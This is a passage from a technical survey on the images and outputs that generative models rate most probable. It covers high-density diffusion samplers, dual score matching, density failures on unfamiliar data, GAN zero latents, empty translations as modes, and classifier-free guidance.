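In a last experiment they damaged one channel by reversing the signs of its largest weights, one more each time, up to 39. Most of the changes made little difference to the portrait. Eventually the search could no longer move away from ŵ, and it returned the face at the centre of the latent space. Someone who saw only that ordinary portrait could not tell that the channel had been damaged.

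## Measurements of the images a generative model rates most probable

Feature visualisation needs an image prior because a class score doesn't depend on how likely an image is. A generative model's density does depend on it, yet in the toy models of normal distributions and coin-like pixels the densest image was blank or nearly so. Measurements on trained image models have since given similar results, so the densest image need not look like an especially good photograph.

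### A sampler that seeks high density

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski and colleagues looked for dense images by altering a diffusion sampler. It starts from random noise and removes noise in the ordinary way until it reaches a chosen noise level. From that switch onward it follows the equation

dy = [f(s) y − g(s)² ∇ log p_s(y)] ds

Here y is the current image, and s is a time that decreases to zero as the noise disappears. The function f describes how the noising process rescales the image, g sets how fast that process adds noise, and ∇ log p_s is the density gradient at time s. Since s decreases, ds is negative, so the second term moves the image up the density gradient.

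The high-density sampler uses the equation of the usual random sampler without its noise term. The usual deterministic sampler also adds no noise, but it compensates by halving the gradient term, which keeps the images as spread out as they should be. The high-density sampler keeps the gradient term at full strength, so it pulls images too far towards dense regions.

Men's heights, which average 1.78 m with a standard deviation of 7 cm, illustrate the effect of the switch. Suppose the noise at the switch has a standard deviation of 70 cm and the noisy height is one standard deviation above its centre. The usual deterministic sampler again ends at 1.85 m, while the high-density sampler ends at 1.787 m, less than a centimetre from the peak. If the switch comes later, when the noise's standard deviation has fallen to 7 cm, the high-density sampler ends at 1.83 m.

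For normally distributed data such as these heights, the sampler reaches exactly the mode of p(x₀ | x_t) (apart from a tiny error due to leftover noise), where p(x₀ | x_t) is the distribution of clean images that could have produced the noisy image at the switch. When the noise at the switch is heavy, this is nearly the mode of all clean images.

For data that are not normally distributed, the exact equation has another term, which contains third derivatives of the log density. These derivatives are zero for a normal distribution because its log density is quadratic. Computing the term would make each step require at least 6,000 times as much computation for the small CIFAR-10 images, and roughly 400,000 times as much for images of 256 by 256 pixels. Karczewski and colleagues also constructed a mixture of three normal distributions in which the mode jumps as the noise decreases, so no smooth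 path leads to it. They therefore used the equation without this term for photographs too, where it finds images of high density but not necessarily the mode.

### Blank, cartoon-like and blurred images

On CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues compared the high-density image with 512 ordinary samples that started from the same noisy image. The high-density image was more probable than all 512, whatever the noise level at the switch.

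They also measured how far apart the densities are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. Lower numbers mean higher density, and they can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed one.

| Training images | Ordinary samples | High-density, early switch | High-density, late switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.17 | 0.24 | 2.65 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 3.16 | −2.74 | −2.10 |
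| Faces (FFHQ), 256 by 256 pixels | 1.01 | −2.58 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 by 256 pixels | 0.77 | −0.66 | −1.15 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the difference between 4.17 and 0.24 means the model assigns the high-density images around 10³⁶⁰⁰ times the density of ordinary samples. A second CIFAR-10 model, trained for sample quality instead of likelihood, gave similar results.

Like a normal distribution, the measured densities have a mode far denser than any sample, but the differences are too large for a normal distribution to explain. In any normal distribution, however its spread varies with direction, the log density at the mode exceeds the average for samples by half a nat, or 0.72 bits, per dimension. The largest differences in the table are between 1.9 and 5.9 bits per dimension.

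Switching early, while the noise was heavy, gave blank images. Switching at moderate noise gave cartoon-like drawings with outlines and flat surfaces, and switching late gave blurred photographs. The training collections contained no cartoons. The results probably vary in this way because the sampler can remove only the detail that noise hides at the switch. Light noise hides only the finest detail. Moderate noise hides the texture but not the outlines, and very heavy noise hides almost everything.

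The results for faces also confirm that the sampler misses the true mode. An exact search should find images of higher probability density after an early switch, because the noise is heavier at that point and restricts the clean image less. But for faces and churches, the late switch gave the higher-density images. Perhaps the cartoons are only a stage on the way to smoother images that the simplified equation fails to reach.

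To test the effect of smoothness without the sampler, Karczewski and colleagues blurred 192 real face photographs at six strengths each, which gave 1,344 images including the originals. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across these images, log density had a 97% correlation with smaller file size after PNG compression, which they used to measure how little information an image contained.

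Six-sevenths of those images were blurred, which makes the correlation less impressive, because heavy blur both shrinks the file and raises the density. The correlation might be weaker for unaltered photographs. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025), in *Devil is in the Details*, measured the same relationship without artificial blur, using a generative model of ImageNet photographs. The correlation was still strong, peaking at 84% when they measured the density of slightly noisy images rather than clean ones.

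### Why simple images win

Density is probability divided by volume, and the probability of a detailed kind of picture is spread over an enormous number of variations. In a photograph of a lawn, each blade of grass could lean a little differently and the picture would be just as plausible. A clear sky has far fewer such variations. Even if photographs of lawns are much more common than photographs of clear skies, each one may have a much lower density.

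Guth and colleagues express this with two classes of images, each spread evenly over its own region. If a class makes up a share f of all images and its region has volume V, its density is f/V. In d dimensions the volume grows roughly as rᵈ, where r is the width of the region, so

−log p = d log r − log f

In high dimensions, how widely a group of images varies affects its probability density far more than how common the group is, because the effect of width compounds across every dimension. Suppose that only one image in a million is smooth, and that smooth images vary half as widely as textured ones in each of 3,072 pixel values. The density is then about 2³⁰⁷² / 10⁶, or 10⁹¹⁹, times higher for smooth images than for textured ones. If smooth images were a thousand times rarer, the ratio would still be about 10⁹¹⁶.

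A cartoon can have the highest density in this way even if no cartoon occurs in the data. If a model represents fine skin texture as random variation around a smooth surface, the density is highest at the smooth surface. Karczewski and colleagues describe the same idea using local intrinsic dimension, the number of ways an image can vary and remain plausible. This number is lower for cartoons and blurred photographs.

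An image's probability is linked to its file size because an ideal code uses about −log₂ p bits for an image of probability p, so more probable images need fewer bits. PNG is far from ideal, but it also uses fewer bits for flat areas and repeated values.

A model's densities may still be wrong for drawings it was never trained on. Karczewski and colleagues computed the density that the deterministic sampler assigns, so their result is a sound description of the models, but it doesn't establish whether the distribution of real photographs has similar peaks.

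### How dual score matching measures density

Guth and colleagues came closer to that question by training a network to output log densities directly. An ordinary diffusion network learns only the density gradient at each noise level. The gradient gives the direction in which density increases, but comparing two distant peaks requires an accurate gradient along the whole path between them, including regions without training images. Their earlier test with two spherical shells of data failed for this reason.

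Their solution, dual score matching, uses the fact that the peaks merge when there is enough noise. The network takes a noisy image y and the noise variance t and outputs U(y, t), an estimate of −log density. Training constrains how U changes in two directions. When the image changes, the correct rate is

∇_y U = average of (y − x)/t,

where x is the clean image and the average runs over the clean images that could lie behind y. This is the usual denoising rule. When the noise changes, the correct rate is

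∂U/∂t = average of [d/(2t) − |y − x|²/(2t²)],

where d is the number of pixel values. The experimenters add the noise themselves, so they know x for every training example and can compute both targets.

When both rates are correct, the network can compare two separate peaks through the noise level at which they merge. Only one constant is still unknown, and Guth and colleagues set it at the heaviest noise level. The images there follow an almost exactly normal distribution, so they choose the constant that makes the average log density match the formula for that distribution. The second rule keeps the total probability the same at every noise level, so setting the constant also normalises the densities of clean images.

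The network removes noise as well as an ordinary diffusion network of the same design, except at the lowest noise levels, where it is slightly worse. It computes the densities of 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while the usual calculation with a diffusion network takes over three hours.

To test whether the densities depended on the particular training photographs, Guth and colleagues split a set of 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images into two halves and trained one network on images from each half. The two networks assigned very different densities to the same picture when each was trained on 10 or 100 images, but nearly identical ones when each was trained on 100,000. They needed the most data to agree on high-density images, the ones that matter for the mode.

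The agreement between the two networks shows that the values don't depend on which photographs happened to be chosen, but the networks could still share an error because they had the same design and training method. Their average log density on test photographs was close to that of the best existing models, which suggests that any shared error is small for real photographs. Guth and colleagues warn that their method does not control the densities of images outside the data.

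### Real photographs do not have similar densities

Guth and colleagues found that a greyscale version of the network assigned the densest of the 50,000 test photographs a probability density about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times that of the least dense. If the photographs followed a normal distribution with the same 4,096 dimensions, the ratio would be about 10¹⁷⁰.

The photographs with the highest probability density show small objects on blank, often white backgrounds, and those with the lowest are full of texture. Brightness has little effect on density, but higher contrast lowers it. For comparison, Guth and colleagues added a uniform grey image, which had a higher density than any of the example photographs they marked on the same scale.

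A collection of 50,000 photographs can include low-density images because such images occupy a much larger volume than high-density ones. A heavily textured photograph has a vast number of similar neighbours, each with a tiny density, and together they make up about as much probability as the few neighbours of a simple picture. Guth and colleagues checked this by estimating the number of directions in which an image can vary slightly and stay plausible. At most scales, the number was low for high-density images and close to the full 4,096 for textured ones.

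The log densities of photographs vary widely, so the usual explanation of why samples and modes differ needs changing. It assumes that nearly all samples have almost the same log density and that the mode's is far higher. If an image counted as typical only when its log density was close to the average, many ordinary photographs would be rejected. A range wide enough to include them all would extend most of the way to the log density of a blank image.

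The other half of the explanation, that the densest images occupy very little volume, becomes more important. But there is no empty gap between the samples and the mode, because real photographs lie along a range that ends at a blank image. A photograph of a small object on a white background is a long way towards that end, and a textured photograph is far from it.

Guth and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on log density over the pixels, taking 1,000 steps from each of ten starting images. The density rose for the five least dense images, which generally became smoother but developed some visual artefacts. The ascent could not raise the density of the other five, even though they included real photographs well below the density of the best image. They attribute this failure partly to numerical instability near dense images. A direct search in pixel space therefore stops at different places,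 and the first peak it finds may not be the mode.

The densities give little information about how often a kind of image occurs. Guth and colleagues estimate that measuring a class's frequency to within 10% would require densities hundreds of times as accurate as theirs. A density model can therefore reliably separate plain images from textured ones without being accurate enough to show whether glasses or beards are more common.

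### High densities for unfamiliar images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) had already cast doubt on density as a measure of familiarity in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and then measured the densities it assigned to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The values below are again in bits per dimension, so lower values mean higher density.

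| Training images | Test images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The model assigned house numbers a density around 10⁹⁹⁰ times that of test photographs of animals and vehicles, although its training data contained no house numbers. The whole distribution shifted, so the difference was not due to a few outliers. Glow also assigned house numbers a higher density than faces after training on CelebA. Two other kinds of generative model, an autoregressive model called PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, produced the same reversal on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST.

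The reversal occurs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers doesn't give CIFAR-10 a higher density than its own training data. This fits an explanation based on simplicity, because images of house numbers vary less from pixel to pixel. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves trace the difference in a simplified flow to the means and variances of the two datasets.

Because a flow is reversible, they could also use the change-of-variables formula to split its log density into a latent part and a volume part. The latent part was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume part was so much higher that the total was higher too. A model can therefore rank two collections of images in opposite orders in latent space and pixel space. When they changed the flow to make the volume part the same for every image, house numbers still had the higher density,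 so the volume part cannot be the whole cause.

Guth and colleagues explain these reports by the dominance of volume over frequency. Zhang and colleagues disagree with Le Lan and Dinh about whether the models are nevertheless in error. Either way, a high density doesn't mean that an image resembles the training data.

### Using density to control detail

If very high density removes detail, a smaller increase should remove a little, and a decrease should add some. Karczewski and colleagues use density to control detail in *Devil is in the Details*. They start from a known trick for deterministic samplers. Multiplying the starting noise by a number slightly below one removes detail from the image but keeps its subject and layout.

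Shrinking the starting noise moves it up its own density gradient, towards zero. This makes the noise more probable, but that need not make the final image more probable. Let v be the direction in which the final image moves when the starting noise shrinks. The density of the image rises if

v · ∇ log p₀(x₀) ≥ 0,

that is, if v points at least partly uphill. They prove that this always holds when the sampler is linear and give a counterexample for the general case. In trained models it held for 97% of random starting points on CIFAR-10 and all of those they tested on ImageNet.

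Shrinking the noise doesn't allow a user to choose a particular density, so they also changed the sampler's equation. If u is the usual direction of movement and b is the desired rate of change of log density, the new direction is

u + [(div u + b) / |∇ log p|²] ∇ log p

The divergence, div u, measures how fast neighbouring images move apart, which lowers their density. The added term changes the rate from its usual value to b with the smallest possible change of direction. Setting b to −div u gives the ordinary sampler.

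Setting the target density too high produces nonsense, because the networks are accurate only where noisy images usually fall. The safer method picks a rank, such as the densest 1% of samples, and keeps the image at that rank at every noise level. Within such limits, denser images are smoother and less dense ones have more texture, and both can look realistic. The ranks must be set separately for each kind of picture, since images of foxes and whistles, for example, have quite different densities.

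Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, extend dual score matching to noise that is correlated between pixels, which lets one network handle blurred or partly hidden images. Among other uses, they demonstrate a sampler that uses the density to adjust its noise schedule as it runs. Neither project tries to find the image with the highest density, because that image is of no use for making pictures.

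### Setting a generator's latents to zero

The results so far concern density over pixels or something close to pixels. To see a GAN's "most probable face", people often set every latent to zero instead, where the normal distribution of the latents is densest. With face GANs this usually gives an ordinary, rather average face. This is an informal observation, but there are good reasons to expect it.

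One reason is that the latents control what varies between faces, and zero puts each feature near the middle of its range. If one latent turns the head by 30 degrees per unit, zero gives a head that faces forward. Averaging the latents of a head turned left and a head turned right produces one sharp face, whereas averaging their pixels would produce two faint, overlapping faces. The face is sharp because the generator still draws a complete picture from the averaged latents. It learned to draw skin and hair for every set of latents it received, since the discriminator would have classified faces without them as fake, and usually no single latent reduces texture.

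A common technique called truncation depends on the same effect. It moves the latents towards their centre before the generator draws the image:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average latent and ψ is a number between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 the samples are unchanged. Smaller values give less varied faces and fewer failures, and at ψ = 0 every sample is the same average-looking face. Truncation doesn't use the density of images. It replaces unusual combinations of features with more average ones, which generators tend to draw well because the training data includes many faces that vary around them in every direction.

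A GAN with 512 independent normal latents receives vectors whose Euclidean length is nearly always between 20 and 25, so training practically never includes a point near zero. The ordinary face it produces at zero is an interpolation between the faces around it. If the latents divide faces into two separate groups, such as those with and without glasses, the face at zero might belong to neither and have half-formed glasses.

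The idea of a densest latent is even harder to apply to StyleGAN, which first divides its vector of 512 random numbers by their root mean square. This gives every vector the same length and leaves only its direction. A vector of all 0.01s and a vector of all 5s both become almost exactly a vector of ones. All directions are equally likely, so after this step no latent has a higher density than another.

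A list of exact zeros has no direction, so it can't be scaled onto the sphere where every training input lies. The code adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves the list all zeros, at the sphere's centre. This input never occurred in training, so the resulting face shows how the network extrapolates and isn't a mode.

StyleGAN then passes the normalised numbers through a small network to produce a second set of latents, and truncation works on these. The w̄ in the formula is the average of these latents over many random inputs, and an average need not be a point of high density. StyleGAN's "average face" therefore differs from the face at zero, and neither is the mode of an image density.

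### Starting a diffusion sampler from zero noise

A deterministic diffusion sampler also turns random numbers into an image, and the probability density of its starting noise is highest at zero. For normally distributed data, starting from zero leads exactly to the mode. For photographs, the first steps should lead towards the average training image, because pure noise contains no information about the image's content.

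The final picture should probably have little detail, because Karczewski and colleagues found that smaller starting noise gives smoother images, and zero is the limiting case. But their check that density rises along the way used random starting noise of the usual size. At exactly zero, the network receives a blank input instead of the heavy noise it was trained on, which makes its estimates unreliable. As with StyleGAN, the result would partly reflect extrapolation.

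The contrast with a GAN comes mainly from how many random numbers there are and what they do. A diffusion model that works on pixels starts from one random number for each pixel value, and every detail of the image has to come from them. Removing the noise removes the source of the detail. In a GAN, 512 latents choose the broad features and the generator's weights supply much of the texture. (StyleGAN receives further random numbers for details such as the placement of individual hairs, and these stay in place when someone sets the main latents to zero.)

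The word "latent" can obscure this difference because it also refers to the numbers in the compressed image that Stable Diffusion works on. Those numbers still describe one particular picture piece by piece. When Karczewski and colleagues ran their high-density sampler in this latent space, with prompts that began "A photo of", they again got images with cartoon-like features or blur.

### The most probable translation is often empty

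Language models have a similar problem, and there the search can be exact. A translation model assigns a probability to each next word, given the source sentence and the words so far. The log probability of a whole translation is the sum

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x),

where x is the source sentence and the last item in y is a signal to stop. Translation programs usually look for a high total with beam search, which extends a handful of the best partial translations by one word at a time and drops the rest. It can miss the best complete translation if that one starts badly.

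Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find the model's most probable translation, though it is too slow for practical use. Each added word multiplies a partial translation's probability by at most one, so the probability never rises as the translation grows. The search can therefore discard a partial translation and all its continuations once it is less probable than the best complete translation found so far.

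Beam search missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences. The most probable translation was often the empty string, in which the model stops before writing a word. Users didn't receive these empty translations because beam search failed to find them.

A translation model can rate an empty translation as more probable than a good one, even if it rarely produces the empty one. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.1% to stopping at once, and a good translation has 20 items, including the stop signal, each with a probability of 70%. The good translation then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, which is less than the empty translation's 0.1%. Random samples would still contain words 99.9% of the time, but that probability is divided among many possible translations.

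Text consists of discrete symbols, so a translation model assigns true probabilities, and no change of coordinates can move its mode. An empty or blank mode therefore does not always result from how density is measured. Stahlberg and Byrne count the empty translation as a serious model error, even if a 0.1% probability of stopping immediately looks small, because an empty string is never a correct translation. A blank image, however, can be the correct mode of a collection of photographs.

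More thorough searching can make translations worse for the same reason. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, describes an English-to-German system whose quality peaked when beam search kept 10 partial translations at each step. When it kept more, the search found outputs that were more probable under the model but too short. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) also reports that the empty string is often the most probable output. It proposes judging a translation model by a larger set of its top-ranked outputs and by random samples, instead of by its most probable output.

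## Samplers that combine a generative model with a classifier score

Sampling from a generative model and maximising a classifier's score are the two ends of one family of distributions:

q(x) ∝ p(x) p(y | x)^w

Here w is a weight, and ∝ means that a constant rescales the right-hand side so that the total probability is one. Researchers call q a tilted distribution. At w = 0, the class has no effect and q covers all images. At w = 1, q is the true distribution of images in the class, by Bayes' rule. As w grows, differences in class probability outweigh differences in density. In the limit, q includes only the images with the highest class probability among those to which the model gives any density.

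In the earlier mannequin example, head-and-shoulders views have a class probability of 80% and close-ups of freckled cheeks have 100%. At w = 1, the head-and-shoulders views are 200 times as common as the close-ups. At w = 25, the two are about equally common, and at w = 50, the close-ups are about 280 times as common as the head-and-shoulders views.

### What the weight does to two normal classes

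In the example with two normal classes in 3,072 dimensions, exact tilting has little effect. A typical member of class "plus" has a class probability of at least 99.999998%, which hardly changes when raised to the power 100. At w = 100, the average image moves along the pattern m by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation. For the distribution's peak to reach twice the normal pattern strength, w would have to be about 2 × 10¹⁵.

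The result is very different if the model of all images is too crude to separate the two classes. Suppose it represents them as a single normal distribution centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The ratio p(x | y)/p(x), which takes the place of the class probability, is then proportional to exp(m·x). Unlike a probability, it rises without limit. The tilted distribution becomes

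p(x) exp(w m·x) ∝ exp(−½|x − wm|²),

which is a normal distribution centred at wm. At w = 5 the samples have ordinary grain but a pattern five times as strong as in real members of the class, so they are caricatures. At w = 18.5 the pattern is as strong as in the maximum-score image at radius 55.4.

The density pulls the image back towards zero more strongly the further out it goes, while the classifier's push stays the same. The pattern therefore stops growing at a balance point that depends on w, and this time no radius is needed to limit it. Simonyan and colleagues' penalised search finds the same point when λ = 1/(2w), but returns it without the grain.

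### Classifier guidance

A diffusion sampler follows density gradients, and the log density of the tilted distribution has the gradient

∇ log p(x) + w ∇ log p(y | x).

The diffusion model supplies the first term, and a classifier can supply the second. Dhariwal and Nichol named this method classifier guidance in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). They trained the classifier on ImageNet photographs with every level of noise added, because the sampler starts from pure noise.

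Each sampling step begins with the diffusion model, which predicts the mean μ and covariance Σ of the slightly cleaner image. Back-propagation through the classifier then gives the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to the pixels. Finally, the sampler draws the next image from the shifted normal distribution

N(μ + wΣ ∇ log p(y | x), Σ).

The shift follows from the same calculation as the example above. Over one short step, log p(y | x) is almost linear in the image, and multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a linear function moves its centre without changing its spread.

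In theory, a classifier weight of w = 1 should produce images of the intended class. In Dhariwal and Nichol's first experiments, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but people could not see that class in them. With a larger weight, the probabilities rose to nearly 100%, and the images generated for the corgi class looked like corgis.

They also guided a second diffusion model that received the class label directly. Such a model already samples at w = 1 without a classifier, so a classifier scale of 1 brings the total weight to 2. The results below are for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among generated ones, both measured in a neural network's feature space. A lower FID is better.

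| Diffusion model | Classifier scale | Total w | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | none | 0 | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | none | 1 | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 2 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 11 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The two rows with a total w of 1 should describe the same distribution, but their FIDs are 33.0 and 10.9. The trained classifier's gradient is therefore a poor substitute for the exact gradient. For the model with labels, a larger w gives images that look more like photographs but cover less of the variety in the collection.

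Dhariwal and Nichol increased the guidance scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples, whereas a search over pixels with an ordinary classifier produces them almost immediately. One likely reason is that the diffusion model removes most of the classifier's fine patterns as noise at the next step.

The choice of classifier still affects the images. In the small examples of *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025), the sampler followed entirely different paths with different classifiers, and guidance mainly pushed images away from regions where the classifier was uncertain. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used an adversarially trained classifier. Human raters clearly preferred the resulting images to those made with a standard classifier from the same starting noise. This fits the earlier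 finding that robust classifiers have more recognisable maximum-score images.

### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worried that classifier guidance might improve the usual measures of image quality only because it attacks classifiers, since those measures themselves rely on a classifier. They removed the classifier altogether. During training they hid the label from the diffusion model in a random 10% or 20% of cases, so one network learned both the images of each class and images in general. (Hiding it in half the cases worked less well.)

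At each sampling step the network runs twice on the same noisy image, once with the label and once without. The sampler then follows

∇ log p(x) + w [∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x)].

By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals ∇ log p(y | x) if both gradients are exact. Suppose the network would raise one pixel by 0.10 without the label and by 0.14 with it. At w = 1 the pixel rises by 0.14, and at w = 5 it rises by 0.10 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.30. (Ho and Salimans write w for what is here w − 1.)

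The bracket is the difference between two outputs of a trained network, and in general it is not exactly the gradient of any classifier. *Generative Models* (2026) gives a reason the method works better than a separate classifier. A classifier can predict the label from a small part of the image, while a model of p(x | y) has to account for the whole image.

The next table gives Ho and Salimans' results for ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. A high Inception score again means confident and varied labels.

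| w | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

The Inception score keeps rising, while the FID is best at 1.3 and then worsens as the samples lose variety. Real photographs had an Inception score of 332 in the tests of robust classifiers described earlier. That figure comes from a different set-up, but it suggests that strongly guided images are easier to classify than photographs, which fits the exaggerated pattern in the normal example.

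The best FID isn't at w = 1, even though the target there is the true class distribution. The same happens with newer models. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), guidance at w = 1.5 improved the FID of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer, from 9.62 to 2.27. This is probably because a little guidance compensates for errors in the trained model. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes the same explanation but leaves the proof to later work.

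### Colour and contrast under strong guidance

Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours in their samples at w = 4, and *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) still lists oversaturation as a frequent effect of w above 1. *ReGain* (2026) also lists excess contrast and exaggerated fine detail. The tutorial *Diffusion Models* (2025) instead warns that a very large w may collapse contrast or wipe out fine detail. Both can happen. If guidance stretches all colours away from grey, contrast rises at first, but once two bright pixels reach the top of the range, the difference between them disappears.

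*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) traces the stretching to the update. The experiments use autoguidance, a variant that replaces the model without labels with a weaker version of the main model. At every step, the difference between the two models' estimates of the clean image has one part parallel to the current estimate and another perpendicular to it. The parallel part only lengthens or shortens the estimate. In the measurements, it accounted for 50–60% of the difference's length.

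Suppose a pixel's red, green and blue values, measured from mid-grey, are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2. Multiplying these values by 1.5 gives 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3, which is a stronger colour of roughly the same hue. The model works on a compressed image, so the effect on pixels is less direct. Removing the parallel part raised the value of w at which colours became too strong from about 2 to between 2.5 and 3.

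*Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (2025) also attributes oversaturation to repetition. In its experiments, oversaturation came mainly from the broad, low-frequency part of the signal, especially where that part hardly changed between steps. Guidance adds nearly the same change there at every step, and the total grows in proportion to w. Suppressing the signal in those places reduced the oversaturation and left plausible images.

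These repairs keep the guidance towards the class, so the glaring colours are largely a by-product of the update rule and give little information about what the model has learned. The loss of variety needs a separate fix. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) combines its method with CADS, which adds random noise to the label's internal representation to make the samples more diverse.

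### Guided samplers miss the tilted distribution

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove in *What does guidance do?* that guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution, even with perfect networks. At each noise level, the sampler needs the density gradient of the tilted distribution with noise added. Guidance instead adds noise to p(x) and p(x | y) first and then tilts them, which gives a different gradient.

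Their simplest example has two classes that never overlap. Every clean image then has a class probability of either 0 or 100%, so for any w of 1 or more the tilted distribution is the same as the class's own distribution. Yet as w grows, guided samples concentrate near the edge of the class furthest from the other class. Noise makes the classes overlap, so in the early steps a noisy image's class probability falls between 0 and 100%. Its gradient pushes the image away from the other class, and guidance multiplies that push.

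They also study two normal distributions in one dimension, centred at 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. For large w, nearly all guided samples lie beyond √(w − 1). At w = 101, the tilted distribution peaks at about 2.5, but the deterministic sampler's equation, solved from a starting noise value of 0, gives a final value of about 10.

The same equation applies to the example in 3,072 dimensions. At w = 5, exact tilting moves the centre of class "plus" by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. The guided sampler, started with no noise along m, ends with the pattern at 1.5 times its normal strength. So guidance can produce a caricature even when both densities are exact and the tilted distribution contains almost no caricatures.

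Chidambaram and colleagues also show why images deteriorate at a very large w. When the clean data lie within fixed limits, a strongly guided sampler first overshoots those limits and then returns. The network was trained on few noisy images from the region outside them. They construct cases where a small network error in that region stops the sampler from returning. In these cases, however small the error, this happens if w is large enough.

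Adding random noise during sampling doesn't make guidance produce the tilted distribution. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that the usual random and deterministic samplers produce different distributions under guidance, and that neither is the tilted one. With very short steps, the random sampler in effect alternates between denoising an image of the class and sharpening it towards a tilted distribution. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* finds a similar departure from the tilted distribution in models that fill in hidden symbols instead of removing noise.

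### Why guided samples become alike

Those proofs assume an exact p(x), but Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that real networks model images much more crudely without a label than with one. So they represent p(x) as a single normal distribution and each class as several clusters around the class's centre. If each class has only one cluster, this is the crude model from the normal example, and the guided sampler reaches the tilted distribution exactly, with its centre at wm.

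When the data has several clusters, guidance has two effects. It multiplies each cluster's offset from the overall centre by w, which exaggerates the features that distinguish the cluster. It also favours images near the one the sampler would produce from zero noise. In this model the second effect has a limit, so the samples never all become the same image, however large w is.

They tested this on three kinds of diffusion model, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer FLUX-Klein-9B. For some prompts, ordinary samples split almost evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. As w rose, a larger share of samples matched the version in the zero-noise image, but some still showed the other.

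Pfrommer and colleagues used random noise with its coarse components removed as a stand-in for exactly zero, because starting the sampler from zero sometimes gave images full of artefacts. Their test supports the predicted direction of the collapse, but it depends on how well this stand-in represents the true zero-noise image.

### The best latent against sampled latents

Raising w changes the target distribution and the sampler's errors at once, so guidance cannot isolate the difference between searching and sampling. An experiment from 2016 comes closer, because it keeps the target fixed. Xu, Acuña and Duvenaud, in *Generating Class-conditional Images with Gradient-based Inference*, took the generator and classifiers that Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had used to find units' preferred images, and combined them into one distribution over latents:

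p(z | y) ∝ p(y | G(z)) p(z)

Here p(z) is a standard normal distribution and G(z) is the generated image. If g is the gradient of the log of this product, the search for the best latent repeats the step

new z = z + αg,

while their first sampler uses

new z = z + αg + √(2α) ε.

The only addition to the step is the random noise ε. A test then accepts or rejects the new latent so that samples occur in the right proportions. A second sampler, which gives the latent momentum, was also tried.

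The search tended to produce oversaturated images with exaggerated class features, unless it kept each latent within a range typical of the class. Even without that limit, the samplers produced more natural and more varied pictures. One picture of a beacon included a sunset, and one of lipstick included other make-up. This fits the difference between a mode and a sample, since a sample can include a sunset because sunsets are common around beacons, even if they don't raise the class probability.

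The experiment is confounded by run length, because the original search ran for 200 steps and the samplers ran for 6,000. Xu and colleagues found that the search no longer needed the limit when it also ran for thousands of steps, so some of the exaggeration may come from stopping the search too early.

Their only numerical comparison is also mixed. They gave the images to the discriminator of a separate GAN and averaged the log probability it assigned to "real". With the limit in place, the search got −6.00 and the first sampler −5.53. Without it, the two samplers got −9.79 and −7.96, both worse than the limited search. The discriminator's score is a doubtful measure here, because it was trained to tell photographs from the flawed images of one particular generator. Without this comparison, though, the only evidence that sampling is better is visual.

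The search in Xu and colleagues' paper maximises the density of the latent, although they also describe it as maximising the density of the image within the class. The two densities differ by the volume factor in the change-of-variables formula. The comparison therefore concerns a mode in latent space and doesn't show what the mode in pixel space looks like.

### Optimising a diffusion model's starting noise

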